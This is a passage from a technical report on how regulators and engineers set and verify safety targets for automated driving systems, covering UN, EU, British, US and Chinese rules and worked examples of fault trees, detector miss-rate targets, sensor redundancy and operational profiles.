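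Testing takes place in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads. The authority can also run its own confirmatory tests. The European Commission's *ADS: Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026) explains that the choice of scenarios depends on the automated feature, its ODD and the scenarios in the safety case. The assessor may also consider the manufacturer's safety claims when choosing scenarios.

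Confirmatory tests are too few to measure reliability. Even if a vehicle passed 50 tests with scenarios drawn at random from real use, the formula for failure-free demands would give a 95% upper bound of about 6% on the failure probability per test. An assessor who deliberately picks difficult scenarios learns more about the vehicle's weaknesses, but the result gives no bound for ordinary use. The tests are better seen as a spot check on the manufacturer's own evidence.

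*ADS: Approval of the manufacturer's test scenarios* (2026), a proposal from the engineering association SAE, would let the assessor name situations missing from the manufacturer's tests and request evidence on them. The assessor could also vary the tested conditions to check that the evidence is representative. "Representative" is close to the idea of an operational profile, but it could also mean only that the tests cover every kind of condition, regardless of how often each occurs.

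Simulation supplies far more test cases than a track can, so its credibility matters. UNECE's *ADS: Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (June 2026) would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. Many simulators, for example, give the planner a perfect list of nearby objects. Tests in such a simulator can show how the planner behaves at a junction, but not whether the detector misses pedestrians, because the detector never runs. If the simulator renders camera images, the manufacturer still has to show that the detector makes the same errors on those images as on real ones.

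Manufacturers must monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road so that authorities can assess it (UN News, 2026). The vehicles must also record safety-relevant data. This evidence comes from the actual operational profile, but it becomes available only after people have been exposed to the risk.

### No single pass mark

The draft GTR did not prescribe a "single, bright-line performance metric", according to Sidley. UNECE's one-paragraph summary of the proposal mentions no failure rate for the vehicle or any component. It also doesn't mention machine learning or how often operating conditions occur, but a summary that short leaves out a great deal.

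In December 2025, CLEPA, which represents suppliers, and OICA, which represents car makers, filed *ADS: Clarification of statement on use of artificial intelligence* (2025) on the draft GTR. The title implies that a statement on AI was under discussion, but not that the final rules impose any special duty on learned components.

In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who heads safe autonomy research at Warwick Manufacturing Group, praises the rules as technology-neutral. Neutrality has a clear advantage because missing a pedestrian is equally dangerous whether the software is a neural network or a hand-written program. But it also leaves the manufacturer and the assessor to work out which extra evidence a trained model needs.

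UNECE's experts are writing a companion document that gives explanations and examples alongside the regulatory text. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) was due before the working party in September 2026. Much of what the rules and their central benchmark mean in practice will depend on this guidance.

### The competent and careful driver

The UN rules require an ADS to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average crash rate includes crashes by drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. If drunk drivers covered 2% of all miles and caused 20% of all crashes, leaving them out would lower the benchmark crash rate by about 18%.

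The proposed guidance does not turn "competent" and "careful" into measurable quantities. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls the competent and careful driver a general, technology-neutral comparator. Manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply it, taking national differences into account. They may compare the ADS with a reference driver, examine its behaviour, or combine methods, and the document does not presume that any approach is better. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, proposed in May 2026, contains much the same ideas.

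A comparison between an ADS and human crash data depends on where the people drove. Suppose humans crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million miles in cities, and drive equal distances on each. Their average is 2.5 crashes per million miles. A motorway-only ADS that crashes twice per million miles beats this average, yet it crashes twice as often as humans on the same roads. A city-only ADS with three crashes per million miles looks worse than the average human, although it is safer than humans in cities. A fair comparison has to weight the human data by the ADS's operational profile. The proposed guidance asks for appropriate selection and processing of such data, which could include this weighting.

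Another approach is to model what a careful driver would do. UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule on automated lane keeping, does this for situations when another car cuts in ahead. The modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, then reaches a deceleration of 0.774 g.

If a vehicle is travelling at 60 km/h when a car at 20 km/h moves into its lane, the gap closes by 11.1 metres every second. The gap shrinks by 12.8 metres in the 1.15 seconds before braking, and by another 8.1 metres while the vehicle slows to the other car's speed. The model driver therefore needs a gap of about 21 metres to avoid a crash, or slightly more once the time for the brakes to build up is included. By this standard, a crash after a cut-in at 30 metres would count against the ADS, while a crash after a cut-in at 10 metres would be unavoidable.

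The model defines which crashes count as failures, but it can't predict how often they will happen. An ADS may brake perfectly at 30 metres whenever it detects the other car and still fail to detect one car in 10,000.

### Europe's indicative number

European Union Regulation 2022/1426 sets rules for fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that carry passengers or goods within a predefined area, vehicles on a fixed route between two hubs, and automated valet parking.

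The original 2022 text of the regulation requires the manufacturer to define acceptance criteria and derive validation targets from them, as ISO 21448 does. It also suggests an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, based on accident data for buses, lorries and cars in the EU. The manufacturer may use other metrics and methods if it can show that there is no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

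A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each run for 3,000 hours a year accumulates three million hours a year. At a rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, it would cause about one death every three years on average. Demonstrating this rate directly at 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death, which is more than a small fleet can drive before release.

The criterion is also stricter per mile for faster vehicles. A rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour equals one death per 600 million miles at an average of 60 mph, but one per 150 million at 15 mph. A motorway vehicle would have to be four times safer per mile than a slow city shuttle to meet it. This is one reason the regulation's reference to *comparable* transport services matters as much as the figure itself.

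The EU AI Act exempts AI covered by EU vehicle approval law from most of its direct obligations. However, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes later vehicle rules on AI safety components. These requirements include an appropriate level of accuracy, and data that reflect the geographical and functional setting in which the system will be used. If the Commission added the data requirement to Regulation 2022/1426, manufacturers would have a legal reason to compare their test sets with actual use.

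UN Regulation No. 185 may offer a second route to approval in Europe. EU law incorporates UN regulations under the 1958 Agreement either as type-approval requirements or as alternatives to EU legislation (European Commission, 2025).

### Britain, the United States and China

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to issue a statement of safety principles, which the authority uses to assess vehicles. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without automated vehicles. Vehicles could meet the first aim but not the second. For example, if cheap robotaxis drew passengers away from trains, the extra traffic could cause more deaths in total even if each vehicle matched a careful driver. In 2025 the government set a target of putting the Act fully into effect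 in the second half of 2027.

Before the Act, the British engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA (2023) set out what a safety case report for low-speed automated vehicles should contain: a description of the vehicles and their operation, safety analysis, test results and evidence of safety management. The report also has to include an argument that the evidence as a whole is complete enough to support the claim of acceptable safety. An operational profile would fit naturally in the description of operation.

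In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment and crash protection rather than driving skill. The US voted for the GTR, but that vote does not commit it to adopting the GTR unchanged. In its January notice, NHTSA asked whether the requirements were feasible, whether they conflicted with existing federal standards, and how they might affect innovation.

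*The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, points out that a GTR can work with self-certification. But a safety case then loses some of its purpose, because if no authority reviews it before release, the manufacturer both writes the argument and is the first to judge it.

Individual states can require more. California issues permits in stages, with separate applications for testing with and without a driver. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that each application has its own requirements and certifications. The state's rules also define a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". In SAE's vocabulary, that term means a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably for a sustained period. A single missed pedestrian would not clearly qualify under this definition or the definition of failure in ISO/TS 5083,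 so counts of such failures could leave out the errors that matter most for perception.

China helped write the UN rules, and its industry ministry describes it as a co-developer of the GTR, according to People's Daily Online's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). China is also preparing a mandatory national standard. At the working party's January session, its representative described a national regulation based on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions to fit China's regulatory system. A manufacturer's safety case written for Europe may not fully satisfy the Chinese standard.

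| Rules | Who decides before release | Required level of safety | Numerical figure for overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Approval authority of one country, which the other parties recognise | At least a competent and careful driver | No single metric |
| UN GTR | Depends on national law | Same as UN Regulation No. 185 | No single metric |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | National approval authority | No unreasonable risk compared with similar transport | 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour, indicative |
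| Automated Vehicles Act, Great Britain | Government | At least careful and competent drivers; safer roads overall | None in the Act |
| US federal law | Manufacturer | Federal vehicle standards | None for an ADS |
| Chinese national standard | In preparation | Based on the draft GTR, with more detail | Not settled |

### A threshold, a human benchmark or a judged case

A numerical threshold holds every manufacturer to the same limit, and because it is known before the results come in, the public can debate whether it is strict enough. Engineers can also use it to start calculating component targets. But manufacturers cannot observe very low fatality rates before release. They have to infer them from simulations, less serious crashes and assumptions about independent failures, so a precise-looking figure may depend mostly on the assumptions. This is a good argument for the EU's decision to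 keep its number indicative, although that decision also allows a manufacturer to choose a metric that suits its vehicle.

The human benchmark is easier to defend to the public. Someone who shares the road with an ADS can reasonably expect it to be no more dangerous than a careful human driver. The benchmark can also vary with conditions, since careful people drive differently in snow. But comparing averages can hide a new kind of danger. An ADS that prevents many rear-end collisions but occasionally hits a plainly visible pedestrian could have fewer crashes overall than careful humans, who would almost never hit that pedestrian. An authority would have to decide whether the average is enough or whether the ADS must match humans in each important type of situation.

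A judged safety case suits learned components better than a fixed test does, because nobody can list in advance every way a trained model might fail. The case can draw on any relevant evidence, and the manufacturer has to state its assumptions so that an assessor can challenge them. However, this approach depends on the assessor's skill more than the alternatives do. An assessor without statistical training might wrongly accept 30,000 video frames as 30,000 independent demands.

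Mutual recognition makes this dependence international, because a weak assessment in one country can put vehicles on the roads of many others. At the January session, Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for approval authorities also applied to authorities that receive an approval from abroad. The British representative replied that they applied only to the authority that grants it. The receiving country may also have a different operational profile. In the two-city example, an assessor who saw only dry-city results would have had no reason to expect the detector's much higher miss rate in the wet city.

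Authorities combine these methods. Under the UN rules, the manufacturer uses a safety case to argue that the vehicle meets a human benchmark, and the EU adds an optional number. This combination would be stronger if every safety case had to state a maximum failure rate and the mix of conditions for which it holds. The manufacturer could still choose the rate and the conditions, but the assessor could challenge a specific claim, and field data could later prove it wrong.

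Critics can fairly call the UN driving requirements modest, since an ADS only has to match a good human driver and the manufacturer largely decides how to show that it does. Richard Damm, who chairs the working party, denies that the drafters weakened the rules to win over the major markets, and told AFP that the regulation is "not a compromise on safety". His reply addresses the drafters' intentions, but not whether an assessor can distinguish a vehicle that meets the benchmark from one that falls somewhat short.

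The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but regards them as the start of an evolving framework, not as definitive validation of the technology. The drafters also seem to expect changes, since UNECE has already recorded a request to let the expert group develop amendments to both texts.

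## From a vehicle-level risk target to a component target

Developers have to derive component targets, such as how many stop signs a detector may miss, from a limit on deaths or crashes for the whole vehicle, like the EU's indicative figure. To do this, they have to work out which component failures can lead to a crash, how often the vehicle is in a situation where those failures matter, and what else would have to go wrong. ISO 21448 uses the term "performance targets" for parts of a system but does not define it, as *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) points out.

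### Choosing the top number

Other industries have argued about acceptable risk for longer than the car industry has, and Dong and colleagues list several principles that they use.

*As low as reasonably practicable*, a principle from British law, requires the developer to keep reducing risk until further reduction would take unreasonable cost or effort. The principle does not set a numerical risk target by itself. If a cheap second lidar would prevent a tenth of the remaining collisions, the developer might have to fit it even if the vehicle were already safer than human drivers.

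French railway law requires a new system to be *globally at least equivalent* to comparable existing ones, and the United States applies a similar test to new medical devices. The result depends heavily on which existing system is used for comparison, since a robotaxi could be at least as safe as an ordinary taxi but more dangerous than the bus it replaces.

Under *minimum endogenous mortality*, a new system must not add significantly to the risk of death for the population group with the lowest natural death rate. This limits the risk to each person, so a developer would also need to know how much time people spend in or near the vehicles.

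Dong and colleagues think that comparison with average human performance is the most promising option for many learned systems, but it still allows a wide range of targets. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, work through the comparison for Germany, where road traffic in 2019 caused 4.0 deaths per billion kilometres, or one per 250 million. They assume that people will want automated vehicles to be 10 to 100 times safer, and that between a tenth and a half of the permitted risk can be allotted to perception errors. Perception errors could then cause at most one death per 5 billion kilometres under the most lenient assumptions, and one per 250 billion under the strictest. Gottschalk and colleagues call these assumptions ad hoc and ask for a public debate.

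Nobody can test perception directly against such a target. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that the test would require 1.5 trillion labelled images even in their best case. The labelling alone would cost about 1.2 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

### From hazards to a fault tree

The alternative is to break the target down. Dong and colleagues start with a *hazard and operability study*, a method from the chemical industry. A team of specialists applies guide words such as "too late", "wrong value" and "no value" to each connection between the parts of a system.

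Their example is an underwater robot that inspects pipelines and cables. If the object detector misclassifies something, the path planner gets a wrong value, and the robot may come too close to a cable or hit it. The team notes possible remedies, such as keeping the maximum safe distance whenever the detector is uncertain. A remedy can create new safety requirements, so the team repeats the study.

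The next step links each cause to its consequence through a chain of events. For example, a missed pedestrian might lead to a planned path across an occupied crossing, and then to a collision. A *fault tree* joins these chains under the accident they lead to. An OR gate means that any one of the events below it is enough to cause the event above, and an AND gate means that all of them must happen. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) also describes a method that combines fault trees with event trees, which start from one event and branch forward into its possible outcomes.

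Engineers can use the tree to calculate the accident probability from the component failures, or to divide a tolerable accident probability among the components. Dong and colleagues publish part of the robot's tree but no numerical target. They suggest human divers as the benchmark but warn that records of how often divers fail may not exist.

The following road example is hypothetical. A vehicle may hit a crossing pedestrian at most once in 10 million miles. Every 100 miles, on average, it meets a pedestrian whom it would hit if it did not brake. It may therefore fail in 1 of 100,000 such encounters, or 10 in a million. Three events sit under an OR gate:

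| Event, per million encounters | First allocation | After testing the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Perception does not report the pedestrian in time | 5 | 1 |
| Planner does not yield | 4 | 8 |
| Brakes fail | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

In the last column, tests have shown that the planner cannot do better than 8 in a million, which makes the perception target five times stricter. If the detector cannot meet it, the developer can retrain the detector, reduce the vehicle's speed near crossings or add a sensor, and then recalculate. Dong and colleagues expect several rounds of these what-if calculations.

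The engineers then have to check the tree against the vehicle's actual architecture. Adding the probabilities under an OR gate is safe even if the events are related, because the sum can't understate the risk. Engineers usually multiply the probabilities under an AND gate, but this can badly understate the risk if two components share a camera, a computer or a weakness in bad weather.

Developers can split a target by triggering condition as well as by component. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) expresses the expected rate of hazardous behaviour as the rate of the trigger times the probability of the behaviour when the trigger is present. In the ISO 21448 example, the permitted rate of unnecessary braking was once in 10,000 hours. If metal bridges over the road cause this braking and the vehicle passes under one every two hours, the permitted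 rate is 1 unnecessary braking event per 5,000 bridges.

Testing on a route with 20 bridges an hour would collect this evidence forty times faster than ordinary driving, but driving under the same 20 bridges repeatedly would not produce independent results. Both the trigger rate and the braking probability need a confidence bound. If each bound holds with 97.5% confidence, the product of the two bounds holds with at least 95% confidence.

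### The stop-sign example

The British Standards Institution (BSI) has published a worked example of a target for a learned component. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, takes a camera-based traffic-sign detector through part of the ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle. The target for stop signs comes about as follows:

1. A safety analysis of the vehicle sets a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles.
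2. The developer estimates how many stop signs the vehicle will meet in 1,000 miles.
3. The two figures give the permitted probability of missing any single sign.
4. The system architect decides how many video frames must show a detection before the vehicle can respond safely, and how far away the sign may be when this happens. The distance depends on the vehicle's maximum speed and its braking in bad road conditions.

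The detector must therefore find stop signs on the vehicle's path, in the correct location, in 95% of frames where a sign is within 80 metres. Other requirements limit false detections and cap the error in the sign's position at 1.2 metres. Hawkins gives no figures for the permitted misses or the number of signs, so readers cannot check how 95% follows from them.

The example then converts all three requirements into one score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This common measure of object detectors combines missed objects, false alarms and how well the predicted boxes fit. Hawkins requires the developer to justify the threshold against the original requirements, which could be difficult. A detector that finds the sign in 90% of frames, with well-placed boxes and no false alarms, scores about 0.90. It meets the new requirement but misses the sign in twice as many frames as the original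 requirement allowed.

People who did not develop the detector assemble a separate set of images to verify it. The set includes extreme conditions and combinations that human drivers find hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Where real photographs are unavailable, they alter existing ones. They then use DeepCert, a method that combines testing with formal verification, to find how much haze the detector can tolerate. The chosen model's score stays above 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5.

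This is a sensible robustness test, but it does not show whether the detector is at least as good as a competent human driver in fog, which is what Hawkins wants to know. To find out, someone would have to show people the same hazy images. The verification also does not return to the probability of missing a sign. ISO/PAS 8800 requires further validation once the detector is part of the vehicle, but the example does not work through it.

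### How a detector can pass at 95% of frames

This example assumes that the vehicle is allowed to miss one stop sign per 100,000 miles and encounters 500 stop signs per 1,000 miles. It therefore encounters 50,000 stop signs for each permitted miss, so the component target is 2 misses per 100,000 signs.

Suppose a detector recognises 19 out of 20 signs in every frame they appear in, but never recognises the twentieth, perhaps because it is faded. If each sign appears in the same number of frames, the detector scores 95% and passes. But it misses 5% of signs, which is 2,500 times the target. Without a backup, the vehicle would fail to recognise 2,500 stop signs in 100,000 miles instead of one.

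Another detector could have the same score and be adequate. At 30 mph, a car covers the last 80 metres in about six seconds, during which a camera running at ten frames a second takes 60 frames. If this detector misses 5% of frames at random, each independently of the others, it will practically never miss a sign in all 60. The frame score is the same for both detectors because it doesn't measure whether the misses fall on the same sign.

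In *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, Si, Krini and colleagues (2022) suggest that a vehicle should treat a pedestrian as present when the detector reports one in at least two of three frames. They calculate that this raises the detector's score from 90.2% to 97.3%, and state that the frames must be independent. Three consecutive frames of the same pedestrian usually are not independent, and if the detector always gets all three right or all three wrong, voting leaves the score at 90.2%.

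The requirement would be better stated per sign, for example that the detector may fail to recognise at most 2 in 100,000 signs early enough for a comfortable stop. Showing this at 95% confidence would take about 150,000 signs without a miss, or 300,000 miles of driving at the assumed frequency. The development data in the BSI example contain about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, or some 1,200 per kind if split evenly. Even if all 1,200 showed different stop signs and the detector missed none, the upper bound on its miss rate at the same confidence would be 0.25%, which is 125 times the target.

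A map of known stop signs would make the target easier to meet. If the map lacked 1 sign in 1,000 and its gaps were independent of the detector's misses, the detector could miss 2% of signs and still meet the target. The detector in the example misses 5%, so it would still fail. The gaps and misses are probably related, since a temporary sign at roadworks is likely to be missing from the map and may also look unusual.

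### Harmless and critical errors

Most perception errors do no harm, so a target that counted them all equally would be wasteful. A vehicle can usually fail to detect a distant car for a tenth of a second without any effect on its driving. Si and colleagues recommend measuring pedestrian detection separately at distances related to braking, such as 10 to 20 metres and 30 to 50 metres. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) goes further and counts a sensing error as a failure only if it affects driving safety.

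That makes sense for a safety target, but it means nobody can classify an error by looking at the detector alone. In the cause-and-effect model in *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), one element's wrong output contributes to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, so the developer has to know what the rest of the vehicle does with that output.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, turn this into a calculation. They define a *hazardous misperception pattern* as a driving situation together with the sequences of perception errors that could cause a crash in it. The permitted probability of a perception-caused crash becomes a budget, which the developer divides among the patterns. For each pattern,

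P(crash) = P(situation) × P(errors | situation) × P(crash | situation and errors)

Part of the budget has to cover patterns nobody thought of. Salay and colleagues suggest basing this part on a US list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which leaves 0.6% uncovered. That figure is probably too optimistic for a learned detector, because using it assumes that automated vehicles crash in the same ways as human drivers.

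The case study concerns a vehicle that approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. A lidar detector looks for the car ten times a second and sends its results to a tracker, a program that follows objects from frame to frame and forgets the car only after nine missed frames in a row. In the study's simulations, a gap in braking of 0.48 seconds, or about five frames, can be enough to cause a collision. A collision therefore requires the detector to miss the car in at least 14 frames, out of at most 55 during the approach. Without the tracker, five missed frames could be enough, so the same detector would need a stricter target in a vehicle that has no tracker.

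They tested the detector on recordings from Karlsruhe in Germany, with separate figures for ordinary and crowded scenes:

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames in which the detector missed the car | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on that share, at 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames, at that bound | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |
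| Upper bound on share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to the total | 0.0000112 | 0.0000886 |

The total is about 1 in 10,000 approaches. The detector missed a smaller share of frames in crowded scenes, but these scenes make up almost 90% of the total because 67 frames are too few to rule out a much higher miss rate. More test data from crowded streets would reduce the total without any change to the detector.

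Salay and colleagues then assume one such approach every 500 metres, count every dangerous pattern as a crash, and arrive at a bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. At ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, this equals about one crash every 5,000 kilometres on the same assumptions. The calculation is deliberately pessimistic and meant to demonstrate the method, but a reader who overlooked the per-frame unit could easily mistake the bound for a very safe figure.

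The calculation also treats the 55 frames as independent. The paper acknowledges that this is wrong for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. If the detector never recognised one in every 1,000 stopped cars, the dangerous pattern would occur ten times as often as the calculated bound allows. The paper proposes separate formulas for typical and unusual cars. It also accepts that errors from rain may vary from frame to frame, whereas a car with a badly reflecting surface causes the same error throughout the approach.

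### Sensors that fail together

Redundant sensors could make the component target much easier to meet. In the pedestrian example, perception could miss 5 in a million encounters, and testing this would take about 600,000 encounters without a miss. Suppose a camera and a lidar each feed a separate detector, and the vehicle brakes if either one reports a pedestrian. Perception then fails only if both miss. If their misses are independent, each may miss up to about 1 pedestrian in 450, since the product of the two probabilities is 5 in a million. Testing each detector would then take only about 1,650 encounters without a miss, even at the 97.5% confidence each needs for the pair to reach 95%.

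For the lenient German target, Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that two independent systems would need about 28,700 times less test data than one. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* argues for this kind of design and criticises the usual one, in which the vehicle combines data from all sensors into one model of its surroundings and may not be able to drive safely if a sensor fails.

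Separate systems can still make the same mistakes. If each detector misses with probability p, then

P(both miss) = p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the detectors always miss together. With p at 1 in 450, a correlation of only 0.01 raises the joint failure probability from 5 to 27 in a million, more than five times the budget. A correlation of 0.6 raises it to over 1,300 in a million.

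Gottschalk and colleagues trained neural networks on the same image classification task and found correlations close to 0.6 even between the most diverse ones, which differed in training data, design and starting weights. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but the individual networks then performed worse. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, helped more but still fell well short of independence. The datasets were small and academic, so 0.6 is not an estimate for a camera and a lidar on the road. The experiments show, however, that training networks separately is not enough to justify multiplying their failure probabilities.

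Some causes of failure affect one sensor, and others affect several. Direct sunlight can blind a camera while a radar continues to measure distances correctly. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which classifies faults in outward-looking sensors, considers it reasonable to assume independent failures in that case. It considers the assumption unsafe for software faults that freeze or delay data before the vehicle combines the sensors' data, and for calibration faults, which shift the measured positions of objects while each sensor still appears healthy. Training can add another shared cause. If the annotators overlooked people in wheelchairs and both detectors were trained on their labels, both may miss the same person.

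A fault tree can include a shared cause as a separate branch under an OR gate. Of the 5 failures allowed per million encounters, the developer could reserve 4 for shared causes and 1 for independent misses, which would allow each detector to miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000. But the developer then has to show that shared causes produce fewer than 4 failures per million encounters. Testing this directly would take 750,000 encounters in which the two detectors never missed together, more than the test of a single detector would have needed. So redundancy can make a vehicle much safer without making its safety much easier to prove. It reduces the testing needed only if engineers can identify the important shared causes and test them separately, for instance by measuring both detectors in heavy rain and combining the result with how often such rain occurs. Werling and colleagues include an analysis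 of dependent performance in their framework.

### Targets for planning and control

For a learned planner, the target has to cover a whole manoeuvre, because a single planning decision, unlike a detector's output for one frame, often cannot be judged right or wrong by itself. If a vehicle hesitates halfway through a left turn, for example, the next decision may complete the turn safely or leave the vehicle stopped in front of oncoming traffic.

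Suppose that left turns across traffic are allowed to cause one crash in 10 million miles, and that the vehicle makes one such turn every 5 miles. The target is then one crash in 2 million turns. This target should apply to the whole turn and not be divided among the planner's decisions, because each decision changes the situation in which the planner makes the next one. For example, if a turn takes eight seconds and the planner makes ten decisions a second, dividing the target by 80 would not give a valid limit per decision. The requirement should define when the turn begins and ends, and what counts as failure. Besides a crash, failure could include forcing another driver to brake hard.

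Requirements for learned control should also limit the largest deviation during a manoeuvre, because that shows whether the vehicle left its lane. A steering controller that stays within 10 centimetres of its path 99% of the time is outside that range for an average of 36 seconds in every hour, and the percentage doesn't show how far off it is during those seconds.

ISO 21448 has a separate list of methods for analysing a vehicle's planning function. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies some of these methods to a planner based on model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises the vehicle's path over a short period ahead. The analysis covers boundary values, dependencies between functions and triggering conditions that affect several parts at once. Such an analysis can supply the events for a fault tree, but their probabilities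 must come from another source.

A planner target must also specify how good the perception is. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) finds that failures of the driving policy, including its safety monitors, dominate the risk in its model. In some of its experiments, the policy fails in 1 of 1,000 hazards when perception has failed, and in 1 of 100,000 or 1 million when perception works. If perception failed in 1 of 10,000 hazards, it would add only 1 accident per 10 million hazards, while the policy alone would cause up to 1 per 100,000.

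This result depends on the assumption that the policy avoids an accident in 999 out of 1,000 perception failures. That may be plausible when perception detects a pedestrian late. If perception misses pedestrians entirely and the vehicle hits half of those missed, perception failures would cause 5 accidents in 100,000 hazards, five times as many as the policy's own errors.

The planner also affects how often a dangerous situation arises. Salay and colleagues give the example of a driving policy that avoids busy roads because its object detector performs poorly there. A planner might also wait for a very large gap before each left turn and easily meet its target per turn, while the drivers behind lose patience or run into the vehicle, so the developer would need another target to cover the waiting.

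## Building an operational profile from an operational design domain

A component target depends on how often the vehicle meets the relevant situation. The stop-sign calculation assumed 500 signs per 1,000 miles, and the two-city example assumed that 1% or 10% of pedestrians appear in heavy rain at night. An ODD contains no such figures, so the developer has to add them by choosing attributes from the ODD, dividing them into operating conditions, estimating each condition's share of use and stating how uncertain the shares are. This procedure works well with two or three attributes but starts to fail with ten.

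### Attributes and conditions

The obvious starting point is ISO 34503, in which ISO (2023) lists the attributes of an ODD and gives rules for writing one down. Its list has three groups:

- scenery, which covers things that stay in place, such as lanes, road surfaces and junctions
- environmental conditions, such as rain, snow, wind, lighting and airborne particles
- dynamic elements, meaning other road users and the vehicle itself

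According to *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), the machine-readable format OpenODD uses much the same groups.

ISO 34503 separates the ODD from the *target operational domain*, the real conditions where the vehicle will be deployed. ISO acknowledges that no practical ODD definition covers everything that occurs there. It is less clear about which is larger, since it expects the target domain to go beyond the ODD in one passage and the reverse in another. An operational profile has to describe the target domain, with an extra condition for everything outside the ODD. None of the standard's clause headings concerns how often a condition occurs.

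An attribute belongs in a detector's profile if it changes how often the detector fails. Lighting clearly affects how often a camera-based detector fails, but air temperature may not. The developer then divides each attribute into levels. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives an example with three kinds of weather (clear, rain, fog), three road types and three times of day, which makes 27 conditions. According to the paper, ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the boundaries between levels to other standards or, where there are none, to expert judgement.

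The boundaries between categories in the profile should separate conditions in which the detector performs differently, and they must mean the same thing in every data source. If the weather service counts 4 mm an hour as heavy rain but the people who label the test images judge by whether the windscreen is wet, the share of use and the miss rate for heavy rain describe different conditions.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, show that dividing test results by weather and time of day can reveal large differences in performance. They tested an object detector on 10,000 images from BDD100K, a public collection of driving scenes. It found 65% of all people in the images and 65% of those in clear daylight, but 58% of those on rainy nights and only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk.

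Conditions with few examples, like this one, are sensitive to wrong labels. Mislabeling 1% of the 4,242 people in clear daylight as standing in fog at dawn or dusk would raise the detector's apparent success rate in that condition from 23% to about 51%.

### Estimating the shares

Before launch, the developer has no fleet of its own to measure. It can combine traffic counts, weather records and logs from ordinary cars, but these sources use different units. A weather station records hours of rain, a vehicle log records miles, and a pedestrian detector needs shares of pedestrians. If condition i makes up a share mᵢ of the miles and the vehicle meets dᵢ pedestrians per mile in it, then its share of demands is

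wᵢ = mᵢdᵢ / (m₁d₁ + m₂d₂ + … + mₘdₘ)

Suppose 4% of miles are driven in heavy rain at night, when there are a quarter as many pedestrians per mile as at other times. If each pedestrian encounter counts as a demand, these conditions account for 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.96), or about 1%, of demands. Using the share of miles instead would overstate this about fourfold. A planner that avoids busy roads also changes the share of demands in each condition.

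Production cars can supply some of the data. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) argues that developers should use field experience when analysing the ODD under ISO 21448. It points out that some events, such as a driver unexpectedly taking over, only show up in customers' vehicles.

Any estimated share is uncertain, and the usual way to express this is a *Dirichlet distribution*, a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to 1. It has one parameter per condition, which works like a count. The developer starts with prior counts and adds the observed ones. The estimated share of a condition is its count divided by the total. Here is a small hypothetical example with a prior count of 1 for each condition:

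| Condition | Prior count | Observed pedestrians | Updated count | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No heavy rain, day | 1 | 120 | 121 | 60.5% |
| No heavy rain, night | 1 | 60 | 61 | 30.5% |
| Heavy rain, day | 1 | 14 | 15 | 7.5% |
| Heavy rain, night | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5% |
| Total | 4 | 196 | 200 | 100% |

The 95% range for heavy rain at night runs from about 0.3% to 3.6%. If the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 100 in that condition and 1 in 10,000 in the other three, its overall miss rate could be from 0.00013 to 0.00046. The upper figure is more than three times the lower one, even though this example assumes the developer knows the detector's performance in each condition exactly.

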